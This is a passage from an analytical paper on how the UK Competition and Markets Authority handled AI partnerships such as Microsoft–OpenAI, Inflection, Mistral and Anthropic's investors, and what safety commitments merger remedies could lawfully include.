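Each of these choices made sense when the CMA made it. In 2019 OpenAI had no products on sale in the UK, so the CMA would probably have struggled to show that the deal met the size test, let alone that it threatened competition there. By February 2023 ChatGPT had been out for two months and Microsoft was investing $10 billion, but Microsoft's influence over OpenAI was more than three years old. Even if the four-month period had started with the briefing note, it would have ended at the beginning of June 2023, well before the board crisis.

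As a result, Microsoft's investment grew from $1 billion to more than $13 billion without any UK merger review of its effects on competition. The same problem makes it hard to use merger control to obtain safety commitments. The CMA would have had the most leverage when OpenAI most needed the money, probably around the January 2023 investment, but by then it did not regard the deal as a new merger. To keep this leverage, an authority has to investigate a partnership when the partner first gains influence, when the developer may look too small to matter.

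The CMA's March 2025 finding covers only the partnership "in its current form". If Microsoft later gained de facto control, that would be a new merger, and a new four-month period would begin.

### Commercial policy and the board's reasons

The three levels of control all concern a company's "policy", which in merger law means commercial policy. The CMA's guidance defines it as the target's behaviour in the marketplace, including its strategic direction and its ability to set and achieve commercial objectives. How carefully OpenAI tests its models matters only so far as it helps show who runs the business.

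Safety work comes up in the CMA's decision as evidence about control. To show its independence, OpenAI told the CMA that it alone decided which models to develop and how to divide its resources between research and training, safety work and commercial products. A finding that Microsoft set OpenAI's safety budget could have counted towards control, but the CMA would still have had to show that the change of control threatened competition.

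The CMA handled the November crisis similarly, asking whether Microsoft had brought Altman back. It found that the board's reasons for dismissing him were unrelated to Microsoft, and cited in a footnote an article in *The Economist* in which Toner and McCauley had explained their concerns. It did not assess whether those concerns were justified or whether the change of board made OpenAI's models more dangerous.

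The crisis also matters to people concerned about safety, because the non-profit's board was OpenAI's internal check on its managers. When the board used its strongest power, the managers, the staff and the largest investor forced it to back down within four days. An investor's ability to help overturn such a check may be dangerous even if it leaves competition unharmed, and the CMA had no mandate to address that danger.

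### Criticism of the decision

The campaign group Foxglove said the decision showed that the CMA had been "defanged", according to the BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe*. Heise online's *Microsoft & OpenAI* reports that the group linked the outcome to a change of leadership at the CMA. About six weeks earlier, the government had removed the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, and appointed Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon in the UK. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright describes the unexpected change as a clear message from the government that the CMA needed to do more to encourage growth and investment.

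The timing lends the criticism some support, but the chair was replaced in the same weeks that Microsoft's exclusivity was loosened, so either event could have influenced the decision. Most of the evidence the CMA relied on, such as the new investors and Microsoft's short notice of Altman's dismissal, predates both. Outsiders cannot check how strong the opposing evidence was because parts of the published text are redacted. Macfarlanes suggests that the CMA may have been relieved to avoid a contentious full review while the government was stressing growth.

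Others criticised the delay, since the CMA had dealt with other AI partnerships within months. The authority replied that it was "not blind to the length of time", as ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal* reported. Joel Bamford, the CMA's head of mergers, said the authority had found that Microsoft had not moved from material influence over OpenAI to de facto control, so the CMA had no change to assess for its effect on competition. The CMA also wrote that its lack of jurisdiction "does not constitute a finding that no competition concerns arise".

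### Changes to the partnership since the decision

When the CMA made its decision, OpenAI was planning to become a public benefit corporation, a company with ordinary shares and a stated public purpose. The CMA noted that nobody yet knew how large Microsoft's interest would be. OpenAI completed the change in October 2025, after the attorneys general of Delaware and California had reviewed it, and its non-profit foundation kept control, as Fortune (2025) reported. Microsoft (2025) said its stake was roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion, and would have been 32.5% without OpenAI's recent funding rounds.

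In April 2026 the companies amended their agreement again. Microsoft (2026) presented the new terms as a simplification, but they also ended most of what remained of its exclusivity. The main terms have changed as follows:

| Term | March 2025, when the CMA decided | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Microsoft has first refusal on new capacity and exclusivity over the API | No right of first refusal; API exclusive to Azure until AGI; OpenAI commits to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services | OpenAI may serve customers on any cloud; its products normally launch first on Azure |
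| Licence | Exclusive, with exceptions including AGI | Exclusive until AGI; rights to models and products run to 2032 and cover models developed after AGI | Non-exclusive, to 2032 |
| Revenue sharing | Each company pays the other | OpenAI's payments continue until an expert panel verifies AGI | Only OpenAI pays, until 2030 and up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's interest | Capped share of profits | Roughly 27% of the new corporation | Still a major shareholder |

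OpenAI had commercial reasons to want the April changes. Two months earlier, Amazon had promised it an investment of as much as $50 billion, and OpenAI had added $100 billion over eight years to its contract with Amazon's cloud business, according to index.vn. The same report quoted an April memo in which OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, complained that the Microsoft partnership limited OpenAI's reach among business customers. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models and in exchange stopped paying OpenAI a share of the revenue from reselling them, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026).

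The two companies are still closely tied financially. Microsoft earned about $10 billion from its agreements with OpenAI, almost 11% of its revenue, in the quarter it reported in October 2026, according to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026). Microsoft has a lot to lose if OpenAI takes its business elsewhere, which gives OpenAI some bargaining power.

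The CMA does not appear to have reviewed either set of changes. In June 2026 its case page still listed nothing later than the publication of the full decision on 15 April 2025. A new merger case would have been hard to build. A 27% stake would generally be enough for material influence, but Microsoft already had that influence, and the changes to computing and licensing reduced its hold over OpenAI.

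The October 2025 agreement included terms that touch on safety. Microsoft said that its rights to models developed after AGI came "with appropriate safety guardrails", but did not explain what these were. If OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, an independent expert panel would have to verify the claim. The panel's main job was to settle when payments and certain rights would end, and confirming that a model was AGI would not have obliged anyone to test it or hold it back. Under the April 2026 terms, OpenAI's payments no longer depend on its technical progress. Quartz (2026) noted that Microsoft therefore no longer needs to assess whether OpenAI has reached AGI to know what the two companies owe each other.

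### Plans to narrow the test

The UK government plans to make the CMA's jurisdiction easier to predict. The law firm Linklaters describes that jurisdiction as one of the broadest of any merger authority's in the world, and Willkie says investors often cannot be sure the CMA will leave a minority stake alone. The government's *Refining our competition regime* proposes limiting the CMA to a fixed list of factors when it assesses material influence and de facto control. Hogan Lovells lists them as shareholdings or voting rights (of at least 15%, for example), board representation, special voting or veto rights, access to confidential strategic information, and commercial, financial or consultancy arrangements.

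The government included a Competition Reform Bill in the King's Speech in May 2026, but by the end of October it had not published its response to the consultation. Norton Rose Fulbright expects the new list to make little practical difference. That seems right for AI partnerships, because "commercial, financial or consultancy arrangements" would cover the computing contracts and licences through which Microsoft influenced OpenAI. The government's summary of its proposals does not mention changing the four-month limit, which was a greater obstacle in this case than the breadth of the test.

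## Hired teams and minority stakes: Inflection, Mistral and Anthropic

Control is only one part of the UK threshold. The CMA must also show that the buyer has gained an "enterprise", and that the companies are large enough in the UK. In 2024 it applied these tests to four AI deals besides Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. These were Microsoft's hiring of Inflection AI's team, its partnership with the French developer Mistral AI, and the stakes that Amazon and Google took in Anthropic. Only the Inflection deal qualified as a merger, and the CMA cleared it.

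### What counts as an enterprise

Under the Enterprise Act 2002, an enterprise is "the activities, or part of the activities, of a business". In its decision on the Inflection deal, *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), the CMA explained that an enterprise need not be a company, reach a minimum size or contain any particular mix of assets. A group of employees can be enough if their know-how allows a business activity to continue.

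The definition excludes "bare assets", so a company that buys a rival's used computers or recruits three of its engineers has not merged with it. In a 2015 case about the ferry operator SeaFrance, the Supreme Court held that the buyer of an enterprise, unlike a buyer of bare assets, gets more than it could have got by buying equipment and hiring staff separately on the open market. The extra comes from the business having already used those assets together. The CMA also looks for "economic continuity", meaning that the activity carries on under the buyer.

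### The size tests

A deal must also meet at least one of three size tests, which Macfarlanes' *Refining the UK competition regime* lists as the turnover test, the share of supply test and the "hybrid" test. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 set the current figures, which took effect on 1 January 2025:

- Turnover. The target's UK turnover is more than £100 million.
- Share of supply. Both companies supply or buy the same kind of goods or services, and together they account for at least 25% of the total in the UK or a substantial part of it. The deal must increase the share, and at least one of the companies must have UK turnover above £10 million.
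- Hybrid. One company has at least 33% of the supply of some kind of goods or services in the UK, and UK turnover above £350 million. The other needs only a link with the UK, such as customers there.

The new hybrid test lets the CMA review a very large company's purchase of a small one that does not yet compete with it, a deal the other two tests can miss. The CMA decided all its 2024 cases under the older rules, which had a turnover threshold of £70 million and no hybrid test.

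The CMA's wide discretion in applying the share of supply test decided the Inflection case. The CMA may use any reasonable description of the goods or services, even one that does not match an economic market, and whatever measure of them it considers appropriate.

### What Microsoft took from Inflection

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in March 2022. Its main product was Pi, a free companion chatbot launched in May 2023, which the company described as emotionally intelligent. Inflection had also begun to plan a service for businesses.

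In March 2024 Microsoft offered jobs to all of Inflection's employees. Almost the whole team accepted, including Suleyman, who became head of the new Microsoft AI division, and Simonyan, who became its chief scientist. Microsoft made four agreements alongside the hiring:

- It paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property.
- It paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the recruitment.
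- It enlarged a line of credit that it had already given Inflection, and relaxed the limits on how Inflection could spend the money.
- It promised that some of the hired staff would give Inflection technical support for a transitional period.

Microsoft also acquired computing clusters. The CMA redacted the sums and the exact number of staff from the published decision. Inflection remained a separate company under a new chief executive, kept Pi and its models, and turned to selling AI to businesses.

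Microsoft told the CMA that buying Inflection outright had never been an option, because it already had an assistant, Copilot, and did not want a second chatbot or Pi's users.

### Why the hired team was an enterprise

Microsoft argued that it had only recruited people in a free labour market. It said that each employee had decided individually whether to move, that some had stayed or gone elsewhere, and that no offer depended on how many others accepted. It said the licence protected the new recruits, who might otherwise be sued for using what they knew. Microsoft also argued that Inflection still owned its products and decided their future, and that its former staff now worked on Copilot, so none of Inflection's business had continued inside Microsoft.

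The CMA looked at the economic result instead of the contracts. Technology in this field goes out of date quickly, so a model or a patent soon loses value without people who can keep developing it. The CMA concluded that the development team is the core of any business that makes foundation models or chatbots. Inflection's team brought established projects, shared know-how and a way of working together to Microsoft, where it went on developing AI products for consumers. Microsoft could not have gained these advantages by hiring the same number of engineers individually.

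The order of events also counted against Microsoft. It needed the waiver of legal claims before it could make the job offers, which is not how an employer normally recruits from a rival. Afterwards, Inflection needed its former staff to help their replacements, a fair sign that the know-how had left with them.

The CMA held that the team and its know-how would have been enough on their own to count as an enterprise, and that the licence reinforced this conclusion. It did not rely on the computing clusters. More generally, it said that acquiring a team with relevant know-how, "even without further assets", may fall within its powers. It has not said how large such a team must be, though an employer that hires five researchers from a laboratory of several hundred has probably not acquired an enterprise.

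The ruling that a hired team can fall under merger control is the most useful of the five cases for anyone who wants to use merger control to reach AI developers. Otherwise, a technology company could take over an entire laboratory without review by hiring its staff and leaving behind a company that still formally owned everything.

### A share above 25%

Pi was free, and the deal did not meet the turnover test. The CMA therefore needed the share of supply test, and it measured the supply of chatbots by visits from the UK to their websites in February 2024, the month before the deal. The figures came from the web traffic company SimilarWeb and covered 14 chatbots, which Microsoft had chosen when the CMA asked it for data.

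The published decision gives shares of visits as ranges, with Pi and Copilot each at 0–5% and ChatGPT at 60–70%. The CMA counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's because it considered that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI through its 2019 investment. That gave a combined share of 60–70%. Pi added slightly to that share, which met the test's requirement for an increase.

Without ChatGPT, the combined share would have been below 10% and the CMA would have had no case on these figures. It was still investigating the OpenAI partnership, and stressed that it had not decided whether it could review that partnership as a merger. Its reasoning in the Inflection case still held when it later found that Microsoft's influence over OpenAI was too old to review. Influence that the CMA can no longer review can therefore help it review the same company's next deal.

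Microsoft objected that the people it had hired owned no chatbot and so had no share of supply. The CMA answered that Pi's visits just before the deal were the best available measure of the team's strength. Microsoft also pointed out that SimilarWeb missed visits through phone apps and chatbots built into other software, and that the list of 14 was incomplete. The CMA accepted that the data had limits but considered the data a reasonable proxy. For a share of 60–70% of the listed visits to fall below 25% of all visits, the chatbots missing from the list would have needed at least 1.4 times as many visits as all 14 combined.

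### Why the CMA cleared the deal

The case took longer than the usual four months. The CMA paused the timetable from 9 May to 12 June 2024 because of failures to comply with its demands for information, and Microsoft and Inflection agreed to a further 20 working days. The CMA began its formal investigation on 16 July and cleared the deal on 4 September, months after the hired team had joined Microsoft.

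At this stage the CMA asks whether there is a realistic prospect that a deal will substantially lessen competition. It considered whether this deal might do so by removing Pi as a rival to Copilot and ChatGPT, or by removing Inflection as a supplier of models to businesses.

Pi had been a weak rival. It ranked tenth of the 14 chatbots and was much smaller than the ninth. Its visits had barely grown from January to April 2024, while those of many competitors had grown considerably. Inflection's model did well on standard tests, but competitors didn't see its emotional intelligence as much of a threat and thought they could copy the features if customers came to want them. Several competitors knew too little about Inflection to comment, and few of Microsoft's internal documents mentioned it.

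A small company may become an important competitor, so the CMA also considered Inflection's plans. It did not have to show that those plans would have succeeded, but it found that Inflection was no better able to innovate than its competitors and would have struggled to win their customers. Inflection's business service was at an early stage, and none of the potential customers who had looked at it found anything that made it more attractive than those of established suppliers.

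Safety came up only in passing in the Inflection case. The CMA listed it, along with response time and efficient use of computing power, as a measure for comparing models, and competitors mentioned it as one of several factors that mattered at least as much as emotional intelligence. In merger law, a company can harm customers by lowering quality as well as by raising prices. The CMA could therefore in principle count the loss if a deal removed a developer whose customers had chosen it for its safety, but the Inflection case did not raise that issue.

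### Microsoft's stake in Mistral

Mistral announced its partnership with Microsoft on 26 February 2024, the day it released its most advanced model. Three days later a CMA committee that watches for mergers asked Microsoft for information, and Microsoft sent a briefing paper on 4 March.

According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024), Microsoft bought €15 million of Mistral's convertible bonds, part of a €120 million issue whose buyers included Nvidia. The bonds would convert into shares at a later funding round, giving Microsoft less than 1% of Mistral at its valuation of about $2 billion. Microsoft had no board seat or veto. Mistral agreed to buy computing power from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, and to offer its main commercial models there. The two companies also discussed possible joint research.

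The CMA mainly considered whether the two supply agreements made Mistral dependent on Microsoft. In both computing and distribution contracts, signs of dependence include exclusivity that locks the developer in and terms that restrict how it sells its own technology. Azure would supply a fairly modest part of Mistral's computing power, and Amazon's cloud service and the data company Snowflake already sold Mistral's models too. The CMA found no material influence and did not go on to the size tests.

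The CMA's case page, *Microsoft / Mistral AI partnership merger inquiry* (2024), dates the formal launch to 16 May 2024 and the decision to 17 May. In *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers*, the news service MLex expressed surprise that the CMA had thought hard about the deal at all, and noted that Microsoft had already submitted a lot of material, including answers to two enquiry letters. The case took few resources and let the CMA publish its approach to AI supply contracts, which it relied on in both Anthropic cases.

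### Amazon and Google's stakes in Anthropic

Amazon invested $1.25 billion in Anthropic in September 2023 and $2.75 billion in March 2024, in notes convertible into non-voting shares. This was much more than Microsoft invested in Mistral. According to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), Amazon became Anthropic's main cloud provider, and Anthropic agreed to train future models on Amazon's chips. Amazon also gained the right to consult Anthropic's managers and advise them on significant business issues. The CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* adds that Anthropic had to notify Amazon first of any potential change of control, so that Amazon could make a counteroffer.

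These rights look more like influence than anything Microsoft held over Mistral. The CMA wrote that they could in principle contribute to a finding of material influence, but it never decided whether they did, because the deal failed the size tests. Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million. The CMA also tried several ways of defining and measuring what Amazon and Anthropic both supplied, but none gave a combined share of 25%. The Inflection case's list of 14 chatbots included Claude but none from Amazon, so the CMA could not combine the two companies' shares as it had combined those of Pi, Copilot and ChatGPT.

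The Amazon case led the CMA to look more closely at Google. Google had bought non-voting shares in Anthropic and lent it money through convertible notes. It had also signed a side letter, first agreed in October 2022, that gave it consultation rights. The CMA learned of these rights only on 18 April 2024, while collecting evidence about Amazon. It invited comments on the Google deal from 30 July and, according to its case page, *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024), launched the formal inquiry on 24 October.

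In *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA this time reached a conclusion on influence, finding that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic. Google had no votes or board seat, and other investors had the same or similar consultation rights. Anthropic bought computing power from both Amazon and Google, sold its models through several channels and kept raising money from a range of investors. The CMA thought Anthropic had arranged its supplies to avoid depending on one company. Internal documents showed extensive contact between Google and Anthropic, but most of it was technical, and none of the documents suggested that Anthropic deferred to Google's interests.

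The CMA also asked whether any trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had worked at Google. As far as Anthropic knew, none had. The trustees have no financial interest in the company and can elect and remove some of its directors. Anthropic set up the trust to keep the company to its mission of developing AI for the long-term benefit of humanity, so it is part of the company's safety arrangements, but the CMA was not concerned with how well the trustees protected that mission.

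The grounds for the three decisions differ:

| Partnership | Decision | Material influence | Size tests | Why the deal did not qualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | 17 May 2024 | Not found | Not assessed | The investor lacked influence |
| Amazon and Anthropic | 27 September 2024 | Left undecided | Neither test met | The companies were too small in the UK on either measure |
| Google and Anthropic | 19 November 2024 | Not found | Turnover test not met; share of supply left undecided | The investor lacked influence |

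The CMA had a choice of grounds in the Google case, since it cannot take a case further if the deal fails any part of the threshold. It may have chosen influence because the size question was harder. In April 2024 Google's Gemini had between 10% and 20% of UK visits to the listed chatbots, and Claude had between 5% and 10%. Their combined share was between 15% and 30%, so it could have been above or below the 25% line.

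### The five cases together

Of the five AI deals that the CMA examined in 2024 and 2025, one met the threshold for merger review and none reached an in-depth investigation, so the CMA never had to negotiate conditions with the companies. The qualifying deal, the hiring of Inflection's team, had the smallest effect on customers because few people used the team's chatbot. The partnerships behind ChatGPT and Claude, two of the leading families of models, did not qualify, for unrelated reasons. The CMA was too late to review Microsoft's influence over OpenAI, it found that Anthropic was too small in the UK when Amazon invested, and it found no sign that Google could steer Anthropic.

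An investor can stay below the threshold by taking non-voting shares, declining a board seat and leaving the developer free to buy computing power elsewhere. Anthropic had business reasons to keep several suppliers, and the resulting independence is good for competition. However, it also leaves authorities with little leverage over Anthropic through merger control of any one investor. A partnership in which one powerful partner controls the developer's money and chips is the easiest for the CMA to review and probably the most worrying for competition.

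### Newer and larger investments

The 2024 decisions on Mistral and Google cover those partnerships in their current form, so a new agreement that gave the investor more influence could qualify for merger review. The size tests are also easier to meet now. Amazon's UK turnover is far above £350 million, so it would need only a 33% share of some UK service, perhaps in cloud computing, to satisfy its side of the hybrid test. Anthropic would meet the other side because it sells Claude in the UK. If the hybrid test had existed in September 2024, the CMA would probably have had to decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. A developer with UK sales above £100 million meets the turnover test regardless of who invests in it.

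On the reasoning of the Google decision, Amazon's February 2026 agreement to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI would probably not give it material influence unless the agreements contained vetoes, exclusivity or other special rights. The value of Microsoft's stake in October 2025 implied that OpenAI was worth about $500 billion. At that valuation, $50 billion would buy roughly 9% of the company, and less if the price had risen since. A stake of that size would not normally give material influence without another source of influence, most obviously OpenAI's enlarged computing contract with Amazon. But OpenAI had made an even larger commitment to Microsoft, so it did not depend on Amazon alone.

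An authority that wants leverage over deals like this must learn the terms early. The history of Google's side letter suggests that the CMA may not learn of important rights for a long time. UK law does not generally require companies to notify mergers in advance, so the CMA depends on the press, complaints and its own questions.

### The plan to reform the tests

In January 2026 the government proposed to replace the open-ended parts of both tests with fixed lists. The previous section gives the list for material influence. For the share of supply test, the law firm Wiggin reports that the CMA could no longer choose other measures and would be limited to the six that the Enterprise Act already names: value, cost, price, quantity, capacity and the number of workers employed.

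The plans are part of the Competition Reform Bill, which would also give the CMA's board a role in deciding in-depth merger cases, according to Menon (2026), *Overhaul of UK CMA's panel system outlined in Competition Reform Bill*. In the autumn, the wording was not yet final and the existing tests still applied.

Supporters of reform argue that companies cannot plan around rules this loose. In *CGSH response to DBT competition reform consultation*, the law firm Cleary Gottlieb complained that the CMA had in some cases "flexed" the tests to claim jurisdiction over deals with minimal connection to the UK. It said this had made businesses less confident that UK merger control was predictable and fair, and it wanted the government to go further with its reforms. Cleary Gottlieb's merger clients would gain from narrower rules, but the Inflection case supports part of its complaint. Few people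 would have guessed that hiring the makers of a free chatbot with a share of under 5% would count as a merger because of an investment in another company five years earlier.

That case is also the best argument for flexibility. Pi was free, so a test based on sales would have missed the deal, and Microsoft had arranged it in a form the law did not clearly anticipate. The CMA could look at the substance because Parliament had not tied it to particular measures. The CMA response to consultation on refining our competition regime welcomed the government's specific refinements but called more sweeping changes unnecessary and warned that they could also create uncertainty.

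The proposals would probably change less than either side's arguments suggest. Linklaters' *Government proposes amends to UK competition regime* calls them much more modest than other countries' bright-line rules. Macfarlanes expects that the CMA would still have had grounds for its AI partnership inquiries. Solicitors Journal's *Merger reform signals procedural shift, not enforcement retreat* predicts more certainty about which deals the CMA can review, but little change in its willingness to intervene in deals centred on the UK.

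Inflection might have been a closer case under the new list. The CMA would have had to treat website visits as a "quantity" of chatbot services. That is a natural reading, but Microsoft could have argued that a visit is not a quantity of anything supplied. The CMA might then have had to count users or conversations instead, and it found in 2024 that its data on monthly users left out some important competitors. The difficulty with AI deals may therefore be finding a permitted measure with complete figures.

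Greater certainty would also reduce the CMA's informal leverage. Microsoft answered questions about its stake of less than 1% in Mistral partly because neither side could be sure in advance that the deal fell outside the rules. With a clear list, lawyers could more often tell a company that it had nothing to discuss with the CMA.

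## What the CMA may demand once a deal is a merger

If an AI deal qualifies as a merger, the CMA still needs grounds to intervene, and those grounds determine what it may demand. The main ground under the Enterprise Act 2002 is a loss of competition, so any condition the CMA attaches to the deal must address that loss or its consequences.

### From a finding to a remedy

A merger causes a substantial lessening of competition when it significantly weakens the rivalry that pushes companies to offer customers a better deal. At phase 1 the CMA asks only whether there is a realistic prospect of this. If there is, it must normally refer the merger to phase 2, which usually takes about six months. It can instead accept undertakings from the companies that solve the problem. An undertaking is a promise that becomes legally binding when the CMA accepts it.

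Under section 73 of the Enterprise Act 2002, the CMA may accept such promises "for the purpose of remedying, mitigating or preventing" the lessening of competition or any adverse effect that results from it. The CMA repeats this wording in the recitals of its standard template, so a company that signs also accepts this statement of its promises' purpose.

Adverse effects include higher prices, worse products and slower innovation, but they must result from the loss of competition. If a buyer dismissed a developer's security staff to save money, and would have done so however many rivals it had, the CMA could not use section 73 to save the jobs. The merger would have made the developer less secure, but not because it reduced competition.

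At phase 2, an independent group of experts decides whether the merger is likely to harm competition and what to do about it. The group may recommend that the government or another regulator act, or the CMA may act itself by accepting final undertakings or imposing a final order. Schedule 8 to the Act lists what an order may contain, including a requirement to supply a service to a particular standard, which could in principle cover safety. Undertakings aren't limited to this list, so a company can offer action that the CMA could not impose, as long as it serves the same purpose.

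Under its current guidance, *Merger remedies* (2025), the CMA starts with remedies that would restore competition to what it would have been without the merger, then looks for the least costly and intrusive of them. The CMA may therefore be able to stop a merger from making a developer less careful about safety, but it has no basis for making the developer more careful than it would have been without the merger.

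Safety commitments are behavioural remedies, which regulate how a company acts after the merger. The CMA has traditionally preferred structural remedies, such as blocking the deal or making the buyer sell part of the business, because they need little supervision. *A more flexible approach?*, published on the legal news site JD Supra, notes that the CMA dropped its presumption against behavioural remedies at phase 1 in December 2025 but still requires them to meet a demanding "clear-cut" standard. A promise about testing models that do not yet exist would have difficulty meeting that standard.

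The closest precedent for a binding promise about quality is the merger of Vodafone's and Three's UK businesses. The CMA allowed it in December 2024 after the companies promised to spend about £11 billion on their network over eight years. It reasoned that a better network would make the merged company a stronger competitor. A cloud company could make the same argument for a promise to invest in a developer's safety work, but it would have to show that the work would win customers and so put pressure on other developers.

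If a company breaks a promise the CMA has accepted, the CMA can ask a court to enforce the promise, and since January 2025 it has also been able to fine the company up to 5% of its worldwide turnover.

### The rule against improper purposes

A public body in Britain may use a power only for the purpose for which Parliament granted it. The leading case is *Padfield v Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food* (1968). Dairy farmers in south-east England complained that the Milk Marketing Board, which bought their milk, paid them too little. The minister could refer such complaints to a committee of investigation but refused, partly because a finding in the farmers' favour might have obliged the government to act on it. The House of Lords held that he had to use his discretion to promote the Act's policy and objects, and could not use it to avoid political embarrassment.

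*Wheeler v Leicester City Council* (1985) is closer to the use of leverage. The council had barred Leicester's rugby club from a public recreation ground for a year because the club had not condemned a tour of apartheid South Africa in which some of its players took part. Although the council had a general power to manage its grounds and a duty to promote good race relations, the House of Lords struck down the ban because the club had broken no law and the council was using the ground to punish it. If the CMA held up a merger until a developer agreed to outside testing, the developer could make the same complaint, since no UK statute obliges it to let anyone test its models.

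A lawful measure remains lawful if it also has other benefits. In 1905 the House of Lords let Westminster's council keep a pedestrian subway that it had built as the entrance to some public lavatories. The council had power to build lavatories but not subways, and the judges accepted that the subway was incidental. The CMA could likewise accept a remedy that also made a model safer, if its aim was to protect competition. Courts have been less willing to uphold decisions that were materially influenced by an unauthorised aim. Emails in which officials discussed how to get safety terms out of a merger could therefore lead a court to strike down the remedy.

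A company enforces the rule through the Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist court. Anyone aggrieved by a merger decision, including a rival, has four weeks to apply. As in judicial review, the Tribunal decides whether the CMA acted lawfully, rationally and fairly, not whether the Tribunal would have chosen the same remedy. If the CMA did not act properly by that standard, the Tribunal can quash the decision and send it back. In 2007, for example, it accepted that a predecessor of the CMA could reasonably aim to restore competition to its pre-merger level.

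In practice a company may prefer to sign an undertaking rather than challenge it. A case in the Tribunal can take months, and a developer that is short of money may lose its buyer in the meantime. The companies would also find it awkward to attack an undertaking they had offered. However, if the CMA had no power to accept the undertaking, the developer could later break it and argue in court that the undertaking had never been valid.

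### An invented takeover

Suppose a cloud company buys control of a frontier developer whose UK sales exceed £100 million. The developer sells its models through the buyer's cloud and two others. At phase 1, the CMA finds a realistic prospect that the buyer will withdraw the models from the rival clouds, or release them there months late, to attract the rivals' customers. The obvious undertaking is a promise to keep supplying the rivals at the same time and on the same terms as the buyer's own cloud.

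The CMA then also asks the companies to promise that the AI Security Institute will have each new model for six weeks before release. This request fails the purpose test because a rival cloud that cannot sell the model gains nothing from the Institute's testing. The CMA might argue that testing would increase customers' trust, but the harm it found was a loss of access. If the CMA referred the merger because the companies had refused the testing, the Tribunal would probably quash the decision.

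In a different case, the buyer has its own capable model and competes with the target for contracts with banks and hospitals. These customers ask how easily an attacker can trick a model into revealing confidential records. Internal documents show that each company improved its safeguards after losing a contract to the other. On these facts, the CMA can find that the merger would remove a reason to invest in safeguards and leave customers with a worse product.

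In this version a testing requirement can address the harm, but only if the tests cover what the banks and hospitals compared and those customers can see the results, so that they can switch if standards slip. A confidential test of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon would do nothing for competition over hospital contracts. Many people worried about AI want that test most, but nobody should publish its results in full.

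### Safety as a dimension of quality

The second version depends on the claim that safety is part of the quality that merger law protects, as the Inflection case suggested. A business that builds a customer service agent on a model suffers if the agent leaks data or deletes a database, so it has reason to pay more for a model that is less likely to do this. The European Commission accepted a similar argument in 2016, when it reviewed Microsoft's purchase of LinkedIn and treated privacy as something on which professional networks could compete.

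The argument doesn't require a new statute. If two developers each spend more on safety because they fear losing customers to the other, a merger between them removes that incentive, just as it would remove a reason to keep prices low. Preserving this competitive pressure would be part of the CMA's ordinary job.

But it applies only to safety that customers value. When the CMA chooses a remedy, it may weigh "relevant customer benefits", which the Act defines as lower prices, higher quality, wider choice or greater innovation for customers. Somebody who falls ill because a stranger used a model to make a pathogen is not harmed as a customer of the developer. A bank or a government department might refuse to deal with a developer whose models were notorious for such misuse, but the CMA would need evidence that buyers did this often enough to affect developers' decisions.

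Some customers also regard safeguards as defects. A security researcher, for example, may switch models because one refuses to examine malicious code. If a merged company relaxed its refusals, these customers would say quality had improved, and the CMA would have no obvious grounds for siding with those who disagreed.

A deeper objection is that rivalry can make developers less careful. Companies racing to release the next model have reason to shorten their tests, so a merger that ended a race between two of them might make both safer. The CMA would still have to treat the loss of rivalry as the harm and try to restore that rivalry. Its remedy could then leave the public less safe than the merger would have.

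The argument that safety is part of quality therefore works for reliability, resistance to manipulation and the protection of customers' data, if documents or lost contracts show that developers compete on them. It seldom works for catastrophic risks, because much of the harm would fall on people outside the market.

### The four example commitments under the test

The result for each of the four safety commitments depends on which harm the CMA has found:

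| Commitment | If rival clouds would lose access to the models | If the companies would stop competing on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before release | Fails | Could survive, if the tests cover what customers compare and customers see the results |
| Incident reporting | Fails | Could survive as reports to customers; reports of near misses to a public authority are harder to justify |
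| Security of model weights | Could survive where the remedy puts the weights on rivals' computers | Could survive, if customers choose between developers partly on security |
| Halt at a set danger level | Fails | Probably fails |

The security of weights is the only commitment that belongs in the ordinary remedy, because the remedy itself can add to the risk of theft. To sell the developer's models, a rival cloud may need to hold a copy of the weights on its own computers, and each extra copy gives thieves another target. The CMA could reasonably require rivals to meet a security standard before they receive a copy, since the developer would otherwise have a good excuse for refusing to supply them.

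A merger remedy could also include a limited form of incident reporting. The CMA can appoint a trustee to monitor whether a company keeps its promises, and the trustee could require the company to report failures in the safeguards that the remedy protects. These reports would go to the trustee and the CMA, but neither is equipped to judge whether humans are losing control of a model.

A promise to halt development conflicts with the remedy's aim of preserving innovation, and it benefits the developer's rivals. The case for requiring one would be strongest if the developer already had a published policy of stopping at a set level, customers had chosen the developer partly for that reason, and the buyer planned to scrap the policy. The CMA might then hold the merged company to the policy. Even so, the company could propose something less intrusive, such as telling customers about the change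 and letting them leave their contracts.

### Public interest cases

Ministers have a lawful route that does not require them to present safety as a competition issue. Under the Enterprise Act, the Secretary of State can intervene in a merger that raises a listed public interest consideration and make the final decision instead of the CMA. The list now covers the plurality and accuracy of the news media, the stability of the financial system, and the country's ability to deal with public health emergencies. It also included national security until January 2022, when the National Security and Investment Act took over those cases.

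AI safety is not on the list, but ministers can add to it by order, with Parliament's approval, and can intervene in a merger before the order is in force. On 18 September 2008, during the financial crisis, the government intervened in Lloyds TSB's takeover of the bank HBOS, citing financial stability, which was not yet on the list. Parliament approved the addition, which took effect on 24 October, and the minister cleared the merger a week later, although the competition authority had warned that it might harm competition. In 2020 the government added a consideration on public health emergencies.

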